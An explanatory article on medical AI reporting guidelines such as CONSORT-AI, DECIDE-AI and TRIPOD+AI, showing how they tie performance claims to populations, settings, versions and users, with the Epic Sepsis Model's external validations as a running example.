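# Clinical AI reporting guidelines as a precedent for scoping machine learning claims

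## What reporting guidelines do and what a scoped claim contains

A reporting guideline is a checklist of the minimum information a study report should contain. Medical researchers have long used such checklists for clinical trials and other studies, and since 2020 they have published versions for studies of artificial intelligence (AI). Four of these guidelines cover clinical AI: CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI, TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI. A fifth, REFORMS, covers research that relies on machine learning in any field of science. Researchers who follow these guidelines report what they tested, on whom and under what conditions, so readers can compare the conclusion with the test.

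The scope of a claim is the people or cases, setting, system version, users and outcome that it covers. For example, the claim that "the model detects disease X with 95% accuracy" leaves out which patients the researchers tested, where they ran the model, which version they ran, who used its output, and how they decided that an answer was correct.

The patients tested matter because they may differ from the target population, the people the developers intend the model for. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. At the specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without this proportion. If 5% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy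 is right 95% of the time but detects none of the cases.

The setting covers where and how the system ran, including the site, equipment, workflow and surrounding software. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) introduced CONSORT-AI in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. They note that some systems need one vendor's devices and that a hospital may retrain an algorithm on its own data before using it. They also expect AI systems to go through many updates, so a result applies to the version that produced it. The same software could in theory replace a clinician's decision, support it or settle a disagreement, so the 95% might describe the software alone or a doctor working with it. A statement of intended use, which gives the system's purpose, its users and its place in their work, removes that ambiguity.

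The last two parts of a scoped claim are the outcome, which is what the researchers measured or predicted, and the reference standard, which is how they decided the correct answer. The correct answer is often less certain than an accuracy percentage implies. Van Calster and colleagues cite a case in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest x-rays, half of which a model had classed as positive. All seven agreed on only 52. When one radiologist's reading is the reference standard, accuracy partly measures agreement with that radiologist.

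A scoped version of the claim is longer, as in this invented example: "Version 2.1 of the model flagged 95% of the pneumonia cases that a panel of three specialists had confirmed. It worked without a radiologist, on images from one make of scanner. The patients were adults with fever and cough at two city emergency departments in 2025." The claim still needs a figure for false alarms, but a doctor at a rural clinic with a different scanner can see that the evidence doesn't cover that clinic or scanner.

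### Measuring performance and testing it elsewhere

Much of the clinical literature concerns prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop one. Researchers judge these models on two properties.

Discrimination is how well the estimates separate people with the outcome from people without it. The usual measure is the c statistic, also called the area under the curve. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means everyone with the outcome received a higher estimate than everyone without it.

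Calibration is how closely the estimated risks match what actually happens. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 10% risk, about ten should have the outcome.

A model's calibration can worsen while its discrimination holds steady. Van Calster and colleagues review the record of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, on more than 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its c statistic, which measures discrimination, showed no systematic decline over those years, so a reader who saw only that statistic would not have known that the model had come to predict almost three times the actual mortality.

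The source of the test cases matters as much as the choice of measure. In internal validation, researchers test a model on the same population they used to build it, for instance by holding back some patients or repeatedly resampling the data. This shows whether the model has merely memorised quirks of its development data.

In external validation, researchers test the finished model on cases from another time, place or setting. This provides evidence about transportability, which is whether performance holds in populations or settings other than the one already tested.

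Van Calster and colleagues report that a deep learning model for hip fractures reached a c statistic of 0.78 on a randomly held-back set of x-rays. When the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases of similar age, sex, weight and symptoms, the c statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of the model's performance apparently came from the circumstances of the scan. An internal test on a random split is unlikely to expose this, because the held-back images share those circumstances.

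Performance figures tend to be lower in external tests, though the model is not always the cause. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median c statistic was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 at external validation. About a third of that drop arose because the test patients came from clinical trials and were more alike, which made them harder to tell apart. The choice of test data therefore needs its own justification. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) observe in *Targeted validation* that researchers commonly pick datasets for convenience. They use the term "targeted validation" only for estimates of performance in the population and setting where a model is meant to work.

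"Validated" is a poor word for a model. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object that it sounds like a seal of approval when it may mean only that someone ran a study with "validation" in its title. The word is also ambiguous because machine learning researchers often use "validation data" to mean the cases on which they tune a model, as Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) point out in the *TRIPOD+AI statement*. A "validated" model may therefore have had no separate test.

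Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that no model is ever validated once and for all, since patients, measurements and medical practice all vary and change. Even good results from tens of sites would not guarantee good results at the next one. But with enough sites, researchers can estimate a range for a model's performance in places they have not tested. A model that predicts deaths among covid-19 inpatients had a pooled c statistic of 0.77 across 24 cohorts from 16 countries. From the spread among cohorts, researchers could estimate that the c statistic in a new cohort would probably be between 0.63 and 0.87. Calibration was far less predictable. The number of deaths in a new cohort might be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly double it.

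### Reporting guidelines and tools that grade quality

Readers can weigh these matters only if authors report them. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* defines a reporting guideline as a checklist, flow diagram or structured text for authors writing up a specific type of research. The guideline's developers must also use "explicit methodology", so an editor's personal list of preferences does not qualify. Guidelines are meant to help authors report enough for another researcher to repeat the study, a doctor to use it in a decision, and a reviewer to combine it with other studies.

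A reporting guideline neither prescribes how to run a study nor grades the result. Collins and colleagues state both limits for TRIPOD+AI and refer readers who want a grade to a separate tool, PROBAST. Its current version, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. After answering them, the assessor rates the quality of the development, the risk of bias in the performance figures, and the model's applicability to the assessor's intended use.

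Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI describe how they handled missing data, while an assessor using PROBAST+AI judges whether they handled it appropriately. A paper could satisfy every item of the reporting guideline and still describe a poor study. But an assessor cannot judge a step that the authors did not report, or rate applicability unless they stated the scope. People who work on these tools sometimes confuse reporting with appraisal. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* (2026), a review of AI checklists in healthcare, classes PROBAST+AI as a reporting guideline in one table.

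The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) is the main coordinating body for health research reporting guidelines. It began in 2008 and brings together researchers, journal editors, peer reviewers, funders and guideline developers. According to its *what we do and how we are organised*, it maintains a free online library of guidelines, trains researchers, helps groups develop new guidelines, and supports journals that want to adopt them. Enforcement is up to the journals. In *Guidance for Developers of Health Research Reporting Guidelines*, Moher, Schulz and colleagues (2010) advise editors to ask authors for a completed checklist with each manuscript, because some journals endorse guidelines too vaguely for authors to know what they have to do.

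### How a panel chooses the items

An item is one numbered requirement in a checklist. Moher and colleagues describe how items are usually chosen. A small group reviews the literature and drafts candidates. A wider group of experts rates them in a Delphi survey, a series of questionnaires in which participants vote, usually anonymously, see how the others voted, and vote again. A consensus meeting then settles the list, and a pilot tests the wording on people who might use the checklist.

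CONSORT-AI followed this route between 2019 and 2020. Liu and colleagues began with 29 candidate items and invited 169 experts to the Delphi survey, including clinicians, statisticians, computer scientists, regulators, journal editors and patients. Of these, 103 responded in the first round and 91 in the second. Participants scored each item from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant "important and critical", and proposed 12 more items. In January 2020, 31 of the participants met in Birmingham for two days to discuss and vote on all 41 items. The steering group had decided in advance that an item needed 80% of the votes to be included. Fourteen items made the final list, some of them after the panel had merged or split candidates. A pilot with 34 people led only to wording changes.

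The thresholds for including items in such a list are conventions, and panels use some discretion around them. One CONSORT-AI item, on poor-quality input data, received 77% support at first and 97% after the panel reworded it. For TRIPOD+AI, Collins and colleagues set the threshold in the Delphi survey at 70%. An item on patient and public involvement reached 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion, and it is in the published checklist.

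Moher and colleagues, who had helped develop more than ten guidelines, concede that few individual items have direct empirical support. Their best example of one that does is allocation concealment in trials, which means hiding from recruiters which treatment the next patient will receive. Studies had linked failures of concealment to biased results. More often, the panel includes an item because its members agree that readers need the information. Liu and colleagues had to rely mostly on such agreement, since their search of the main US trial registry found 316 registered AI trials, of which seven had published results.

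Moher and colleagues justify the items on scope, which cover eligibility criteria and study settings, by arguing that readers need them to judge whether findings apply elsewhere (external validity). The argument is strong, because a reader who does not know whom the researchers tested has no basis for that judgement. But it does not show that researchers who report their scope will also draw narrower conclusions.

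Some guidelines for medical AI were developed less thoroughly. *AI in Healthcare*, which summarizes a systematic review of 26 medical AI guidelines, describes methods ranging from broad consensus procedures to expert-led efforts with no clear involvement of the people affected. Guidelines for early, preclinical work more often used the less thorough methods.

### The five guidelines

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) places the four clinical guidelines along the path from a computer experiment to a large trial. REFORMS is not on that path.

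| Guideline | Year | Type of study covered | Items | Stage of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Randomised trials of interventions with an AI component | 14, added to the 25 of CONSORT 2010 | Large comparative trials |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early clinical studies of AI decision support, of any design | 17 specific to AI and 10 generic | First small-scale use in live care |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Development or evaluation of prediction models | 27, with 52 subitems | Mainly preclinical development |
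| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy studies of AI tests | The STARD checklist plus items specific to AI | Preclinical development and offline testing |
| REFORMS | 2024 | Machine-learning-based science in any field | 32 | Not tied to a clinical stage |

CONSORT-AI looks short because it is used with the general checklist for trials, whereas TRIPOD+AI is complete in itself, so the item counts do not show how demanding each guideline is. The stage of evaluation each guideline covers matters more for the scope of a claim. A model tested only on stored records has not yet influenced any patient's care, and Vasey and colleagues found little high-quality evidence that systems which match experts at that stage later improve clinicians' performance or patients' outcomes. They wrote DECIDE-AI for the intermediate stage, when doctors first use a system on real patients and its effects depend heavily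 on how they use it.

TRIPOD+AI can be confusing to look up because it has appeared under other names. While it was in preparation, Liu and colleagues called it TRIPOD-ML and Vasey and colleagues called it TRIPOD-AI, and many people still write it with a hyphen. Collins and colleagues published it with a plus sign to show that it covers models built with either conventional regression or machine learning. It replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist for both.

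## How TRIPOD+AI ties a prediction model to a population

Eight of TRIPOD+AI's 52 subitems concern the people to whom a performance figure applies. They cover parts of a report from the title to the results, and each helps readers catch a particular kind of overclaim.

Two recent studies that followed TRIPOD+AI tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) analysed 198,494 visits at the nine hospitals of another system, Mass General Brigham.

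### The items, from title to subgroups

Under item 1, authors state in the title whether they developed or evaluated a model, and name the target population and the outcome. Many people read only the title, and "a sepsis prediction model" could be for newborns, surgical patients or everyone in the hospital. Neither of the 2026 titles names a population, although both studies included only adults. The title of Wong's 2021 study of the model's first version mentions hospitalised patients.

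Item 3b covers the target population, the model's purpose in the care pathway and its intended users. This information helps readers see when someone applies a result about one use to another. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours, but only 4 to 8 to find one who develops it at some point in the stay. The same software might therefore be good enough for drawing up a watchlist but raise too many false alarms for summoning a doctor immediately. The later items also depend on this one, because readers can't judge whether a dataset is unrepresentative until they know whom it should represent.

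Under item 5a, authors describe the sources of their development and evaluation data, why they used them, and how representative the data are. Item 5b covers the dates of the data. These details guard against mistaking a large dataset for a representative one. Collins and colleagues warn that accuracy estimates for subgroups may be misleading if the evaluation data do not represent the target population. However, item 5a doesn't specify how to measure representativeness, so authors might satisfy it by simply asserting that their data are representative.

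Item 6a covers the setting, including the number and location of centres. This helps readers avoid generalising results from specialist hospitals to all hospitals. In the ovarian tumour study that Van Calster and colleagues describe, the models' c statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

Item 6b covers eligibility criteria, which can exclude the hardest cases from a test. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second version's scores in the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. The performance figure for that hospital does not cover them, but a reader who skipped the eligibility criteria would assume that it did.

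Under item 16, researchers identify differences between the development and evaluation data in healthcare setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. Under item 20c, researchers evaluating a model also compare the distributions of important variables in the two datasets, since datasets can share the same criteria and still contain different patients.

These comparisons show what kind of transfer a study has tested. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy of the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023 and tested it on visits to the same health system in 2024. Their results are evidence that the model held up a year later, but little evidence of how that copy would perform at other hospitals. The comparison can also keep readers from wrongly blaming a model for weaker results when the test patients are more alike, as they were for the cardiovascular models.

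Under item 23a, authors report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Otherwise, readers may assume that an average result holds for everyone. Dutta and colleagues found an overall area under the curve (AUC, another name for the c statistic) of 0.89 using Sepsis-3, a common research definition. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who included about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.76). About 68% of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. The overall AUC is probably high in large part because these patients are easy to distinguish from those ill enough to be admitted.

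The authors decide which subgroups are "key". The checklist's only example is sociodemographic groups. In this study, AUCs ranged only from 0.88 to 0.92 across sex, race and ethnicity, so a team that checked only those groups would have missed the drop to 0.75.

Confidence intervals can also mislead when a subgroup has very few cases. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions there was one case of sepsis, and the AUC was 0.80 with an interval of 0.78 to 0.81. A different definition of sepsis also gave one case, but the AUC was 0.04 with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Dutta and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling their data, and resampling a single case cannot show how much other cases would vary. Readers can spot the problem because the table also gives the number of cases.

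Separate items, 12d and 23b, cover differences between hospitals or other clusters. TRIPOD+AI also has a shorter checklist for abstracts, which covers setting and eligibility but leaves out subgroup results and the comparison with the development data. Someone who reads only the abstract may therefore learn whom the model was tested on but not where it did worse.

### Why "validated" is the wrong word

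In the TRIPOD+AI statement, Collins and colleagues write that there is "no such thing as a validated prediction model", repeating the title of the paper by Van Calster and colleagues. They prefer to speak of evaluating a model, although they still use "validation" in item 4 of their checklist.

Van Calster and colleagues first note that patients differ between centres even under the same eligibility criteria. At the nine largest centres in the ovarian tumour study, mean age ranged from 43 to 56.

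Measurements differ too, including some that look simple. In another study, 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours and recorded whether each was using hormonal therapy. The researchers attributed 20% of the variability in the answers to the clinician who asked. A later survey found that some clinicians had asked more thoroughly than others and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that uses this variable would therefore receive somewhat different information in each clinic. More careful measurement can even make a model perform worse if its developers trained it on less careful records.

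Performance also changes with time, and not only for EuroSCORE. Researchers used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build several models for predicting acute kidney injury, then tested them on admissions up to 2012. The c statistics stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the actual rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A useful model can also appear to be wrong because doctors acted on its warning and prevented the event.

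Van Calster and colleagues conclude from this that a single external validation can describe how a model performed in one population at one time, but cannot support a claim that the model is transportable to other populations or times. They find no scientific basis for calling a model validated once its c statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8. They also question some journals' rule that every new model needs an external validation, because it may encourage authors to report one favourable dataset.

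The case for this standard rests on the variation that researchers have measured, as with the covid-19 model whose calibration was so hard to predict from one cohort to the next. No study guarantees the next result, so a standard based only on the lack of a guarantee would be too strict. It would count against nearly every medical claim, including that a drug "works" after good trials. Van Calster and colleagues accept that researchers may call a model's estimated risks appropriate in a particular context if they closely matched what happened there and the uncertainty was small. For a new site, they recommend a local validation study before use, and suggest monitoring the model afterwards.

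### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model. It covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

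Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert threshold they used, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but caught only 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About one alert in eight was correct. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

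Much of the gap in AUC came from how sepsis was defined. As Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis. Its figure measured how well the model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, but hospitals wanted help with the sepsis that clinicians miss. A comparison like the one item 16 requires would have shown the two definitions side by side.

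Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration with a low alert threshold and had not tuned the model to their hospital. The threshold objection is weak. A low threshold causes more false alarms but also catches more cases, so it cannot explain why the model missed two-thirds of them, and the AUC does not depend on a threshold. The tuning objection is more serious because it implies that Epic's published figures did not apply to the model as delivered.

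*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which is strong. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes another study, in which the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. Some of its apparent skill may therefore have come from the doctors. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection.

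Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues did so before they switched it on. The researchers compared the sites at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Hospitals | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
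|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | One academic centre | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | One academic centre | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | Six academic and community hospitals | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | One safety net hospital | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the sites still differed a great deal. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at the other three sites. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before a patient reaches hospital, which is more common at the sites with higher AUCs. They advise every hospital to run its own validation.

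Doctors in the study could see the alerts, and an alert may have led them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and still found an AUC of 0.89. When they used only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors request when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell to 0.75. The second version seems to add information, though less than the AUC of 0.89 suggests.

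Hospitals have been slow to replace the first version. Dutta and colleagues write that Epic reported 125 organisations using it in May 2025. Wong and colleagues write that more than 100 still used it by August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version.

A reporting guideline for journal articles could have had only a limited effect here, because hospitals relied on the vendor's information sheet, which no journal editor had checked. Collins and colleagues intend TRIPOD+AI to cover reports that accompany software as well, and hope that manufacturers and regulators will use it, but they cannot make a company publish. Even for the second version, Wong and colleagues cite a video call with Epic staff as the source of the company's own test results.

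### Disclosure and applicability

TRIPOD+AI's glossary defines evaluation data as data that "should be representative" of the people the model is meant for. However, authors who report that their data are unrepresentative still satisfy item 5a, because the guideline requires only disclosure. Readers must decide whether the study is relevant to them, and the appraisal tool PROBAST+AI gives them a procedure for doing so.

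Moons and colleagues define applicability as whether a study is relevant to the assessor's review question or intended use of the model. The assessor begins by writing down that question, including the population, the model, the outcome, the timing and the setting. The assessor then judges whether there is a mismatch in any of three areas:

- the participants and setting;
- the predictors, including how and when staff measured them;
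- the outcome, including its definition and timing.

The assessor rates the concern about applicability in each area as low, high, or unclear if the authors reported too little, and then gives an overall rating. Statistical analysis gets no applicability rating because analysis is a matter of quality or bias.

The same study can therefore receive different ratings from different assessors. An assessor at a children's hospital would have high concern about the participants in both 2026 sepsis studies, since neither included anyone under 18. An assessor at an adult hospital might accept the participants but want the model to help with SEP-1, the measure US hospitals use to report the quality of their sepsis care. That assessor would have reason for concern about the outcome in the study by Wong and colleagues, who used only Sepsis-3. Dutta and colleagues also tested a version of the SEP-1 definition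 and found an AUC of 0.94. For a third definition, which public health agencies use to track sepsis, the AUC was 0.85.

Applicability is separate from the quality of the research. Moons and colleagues note that developers may have chosen participants well for their own purpose, leaving the assessor with little concern about quality but high concern about applicability. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, a review of machine learning models that look for suicide risk in social media posts, shows how the two ratings can differ. The reviewers marked most of the studies down for applicability because of their participants, but accepted the predictors and outcomes as relevant. In one case, they had no concern about bias in the predictors, outcome or analysis, but still judged the participants a poor match.

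PROBAST+AI also has questions about bias that go beyond disclosure, including whether researchers assessed the outcome without using the predictors. For the first Epic model, antibiotics were a predictor, and an order for antibiotics could also mark the onset of sepsis. Authors following TRIPOD+AI would have had to define both variables, and an attentive reader might have noticed the overlap, but an assessor using PROBAST+AI has to look for it.

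Neither 2026 study shows how the second Epic model performs without local fine-tuning, because every site had adapted it first. PROBAST+AI has no separate applicability rating for differences between versions of a model, so the assessor has to notice the difference at the start, when specifying which model the question is about.

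## How CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI tie results to a setting, a version and a user

The two 2026 sepsis studies measured how well a model's scores matched patients' outcomes. A hospital also needs to know whether patients do better when its staff use the model. Researchers test this with a randomised trial, in which they randomly assign patients, doctors or whole clinics to care with or without the model, then compare outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to using the model.

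That difference depends on people as well as software. Suppose that, of 100 patients with a disease, doctors working alone find 70. The software flags 90 of the 100, including 25 of the 30 whom the doctors miss. If the doctors act on 10 of those 25 flags, they find 80 patients, and the trial shows a gain of ten. If better training leads them to act on 20, the gain doubles, although the software is no more accurate than before. The gain could also shrink if doctors dropped their own correct diagnoses whenever the software raised no flag.

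Software can perform much worse in use than when tested alone. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab. When volunteers asked chatbots for help, the results were worse than those of a Google search because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts.

A trial result therefore applies to a system, its users and their workflow together, and most of CONSORT-AI's 14 items cover some part of that combination. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, a companion list of 15 items for the protocols researchers write before a trial.

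### Eligible patients and eligible inputs

Item 2a of CONSORT-AI requires trial reports to explain the AI system's intended use. Liu and colleagues note that a system may have several intended uses, which may change over time, so the explanation records which one the trial tested. For example, a trial of software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's queue is not evidence for letting the software report on scans by itself.

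Item 4a has two parts because an AI trial can exclude people in two ways. Under 4a(i), authors give the criteria for participants, as in any trial. Under 4a(ii), they give the criteria for input data, the images, measurements or records the system needs. For example, a patient may meet the participant criteria but have a CT scan that is too poor for the system to use. Authors should report this as an exclusion under the input data criteria, and say who judged the quality, when and how.

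When a study excludes poor scans, its result applies only to the people whose scans came out well. The people excluded may differ in ways that affect the result. For example, some may have been too ill to keep still.

The timing of the image quality check also matters. If staff check images before randomisation, patients with poor images never enter the trial. If they check afterwards, leaving those patients out means excluding enrolled participants from the analysis. This can bias the comparison if researchers remove such patients from the AI group but not from the control group.

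Item 5(iii) covers the handling of poor or missing inputs during the trial. Authors report how much data was missing or unusable, how staff identified it and what they did about it, including any change to the patient's care. Where relevant, they report the same for the control group, because a blurred scan can hinder a radiologist too.

### The site, the version and the user

Liu and colleagues warn that an algorithm may not work as well outside its development environment, which includes the location, the connected record systems and the mix of patients. Authors following item 4b therefore describe the hardware, software and cloud connections that each site needed, and any local changes to the algorithm, such as the fine-tuning that all four health systems did before they switched on the second Epic model.

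Under item 5(i), authors state which version they used and whether it changed during the trial. They also say whether the earlier studies cited to justify the trial tested the same version. Without these details, a company could cite an accuracy study of version 1 and a trial of version 2 as evidence for version 3. Where possible, authors add a regulatory reference such as a unique device identifier, which changes when the manufacturer updates the device.

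CONSORT-AI item 5(iv) covers the people who handle a system's inputs. In some systems, an endoscopist chooses the video clips in which the software looks for polyps, or a clinician marks the region of a tissue slide for it to analyse. The result then depends partly on that person's skill, so trial reports should state what expertise and training users needed. Without this information, readers may be unable to tell whether an error came from the system or from a user who departed from the instructions.

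Under item 5(v), authors specify what the system produces, such as a diagnosis, a probability, an alarm or an automatic change to a drug infusion. Under item 5(vi), they explain how people used this output in decisions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a system estimates the probability of skin cancer, and the authors would report that doctors removed a lesion if the probability was above 80%. With a threshold of 50%, the same software would lead to more operations and probably fewer missed cancers. Authors also report where doctors departed from the planned procedure.

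Item 19 covers errors. Liu and colleagues argue that AI systems can make errors that are hard to foresee. For example, changes to a medical image that the human eye can't see may completely change the output. Analyzing errors can help show which populations a system is safe for.

However, item 19 is fairly permissive. Investigators decide what counts as a performance error, which can range from a small drop in accuracy to a failure to produce any output. If they did no error analysis, they only have to explain why, so a trial report could satisfy the item without describing any errors.

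### Systems that keep changing

CONSORT-AI does not cover continuously learning systems, which keep training on new data after deployment. The panel discussed them at length in 2020 but left them out because the field was at an early stage and had no tangible examples in healthcare. Liu and colleagues promised to revisit the subject in later versions of the guideline. They also warned that even small software changes, including unintended ones, could seriously affect safety, and advised developers to record every change under a version number and monitor systems after deployment.

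The omission leaves a gap in item 5(i), which works best when a trial tests one version or a few. If a system changes every night, each version number identifies only the software used for one day's patients. The trial's average result then covers many slightly different systems, perhaps none of which is still in use when the report appears.

CONSORT-AI needs an update because it extends CONSORT 2010, which the *CONSORT 2025 statement* replaced with a 30-item checklist. The statement's developers plan to work with the leaders of the extensions to update them to match, and recommend using the existing versions until then. Researchers reporting AI trials must therefore combine the 2025 checklist with a 2020 extension that follows the old numbering. For example, the description of the intervention is item 5 in CONSORT-AI but item 13 in the 2025 checklist.

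The new general checklist also overlaps with CONSORT-AI. Item 12b requires trial reports to give any eligibility criteria for the sites and for the people who deliver the intervention. Item 24a requires them to describe how staff delivered it, including whether they did so as intended. Both items apply to surgeons and physiotherapists as much as to users of AI.

An update to CONSORT-AI does not seem to have followed yet. Moher, Boutron and colleagues write in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* that the group behind CONSORT intends to contact the developers of extensions about updates. The group also wants fewer extensions, because the number of guidelines confuses authors. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* has entries from as late as 2026 but none for CONSORT-AI. This is weak evidence,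 since the list still describes the 2025 revision of CONSORT as due for publication in 2022.

### DECIDE-AI and the first live studies

DECIDE-AI is for the smaller live studies that should come before a large trial, when practical problems, such as nurses being unable to log in, are less expensive to discover. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to phase 1 and phase 2 drug trials, where researchers check safety and performance before they measure efficacy on a large scale.

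Researchers at this stage mainly study safety and human factors, which include how easy the system is to use, how quickly users learn it and how it affects their work. A comparison group is optional, because a small study usually has too few patients and users for firm conclusions about benefit. A good result would justify claiming, for example, that nurses at three clinics could use version 2.1 safely, but not that their patients did better.

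DECIDE-AI's 17 AI-specific items divide into 28 subitems, and its ten generic items have Roman numerals.

| Part of the report | Items specific to AI | Generic items |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 1 Title | I Abstract |
| Introduction | 2 Intended use | II Objectives |
| Methods | 3 Participants; 4 AI system; 5 Implementation; 6 Safety and errors; 7 Human factors; 8 Ethics | III Research governance; IV Outcomes; V Analysis; VI Patient involvement |
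| Results | 9 Participants; 10 Implementation; 11 Modifications; 12 Human–computer agreement; 13 Safety and errors; 14 Human factors | VII Main results; VIII Subgroup analysis |
| Discussion | 15 Support for intended use; 16 Safety and errors | IX Strengths and limitations |
| Statements | 17 Data availability | X Conflicts of interest |

The DECIDE-AI panel decided, after debate, that users should count as study participants, since researchers collect data about them and their experience can change the result. Authors therefore describe users much as they describe patients, including how they recruited users and whom they excluded (3b), how they trained them (3c), and what their characteristics were at the start (9b). CONSORT-AI requires authors to state only the expertise and training that users needed (item 5(iv)). If all the users in a study were enthusiastic volunteers, a hospital manager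 should be cautious about expecting the same results from a whole department.

Under item 10a, authors report how often people used the system and how closely they followed the planned procedure. Suppose nurses were meant to consult a system for every patient but did so only for the difficult ones. Its error rate would then reflect only difficult patients, and a reader who assumed the nurses had followed the plan would underestimate how well the system might do on everyone. Under item 10b, authors report significant changes the system caused in the workflow.

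Under item 12 of DECIDE-AI, researchers report how often users agreed with the system, why they did not follow some of its recommendations, and whether the recommendations changed their minds. The agreement rate alone is hard to interpret, because users who accept every recommendation agree with the system 100% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The reasons for disagreement are more informative because they can show whether users caught mistakes or overruled good advice.

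DECIDE-AI's items on errors are more demanding than item 19 of CONSORT-AI. Researchers describe how they defined and identified significant errors (item 6a) and list the errors by whether they came from the system's recommendations, the supporting software and hardware, or the users (item 13a). For each, they report the rate, the apparent cause, whether anyone could correct it and how it might have affected care. They also report harm to patients, including indirect harm (item 13b).

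DECIDE-AI also gives researchers more freedom to change the system during a study. Changes that the protocol didn't provide for make the results of a large trial difficult to interpret. But developers in an early study may still be looking for a version worth testing in a trial, so the panel accepted changes if researchers make them safely and report them openly. Under item 11, authors report when and why they made each change and any difference in outcomes afterwards, so that readers can match each result to the version that produced it.

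The panel left two obvious subjects off the list, users' trust in the system and whether they can understand its outputs, because researchers have no generally accepted way to measure either. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing items this way favours caution, since only widely accepted ideas get enough support. They also stress that authors don't have to study everything on the list. A team that didn't measure how quickly users learned the system can satisfy item 14b by saying so and explaining why.

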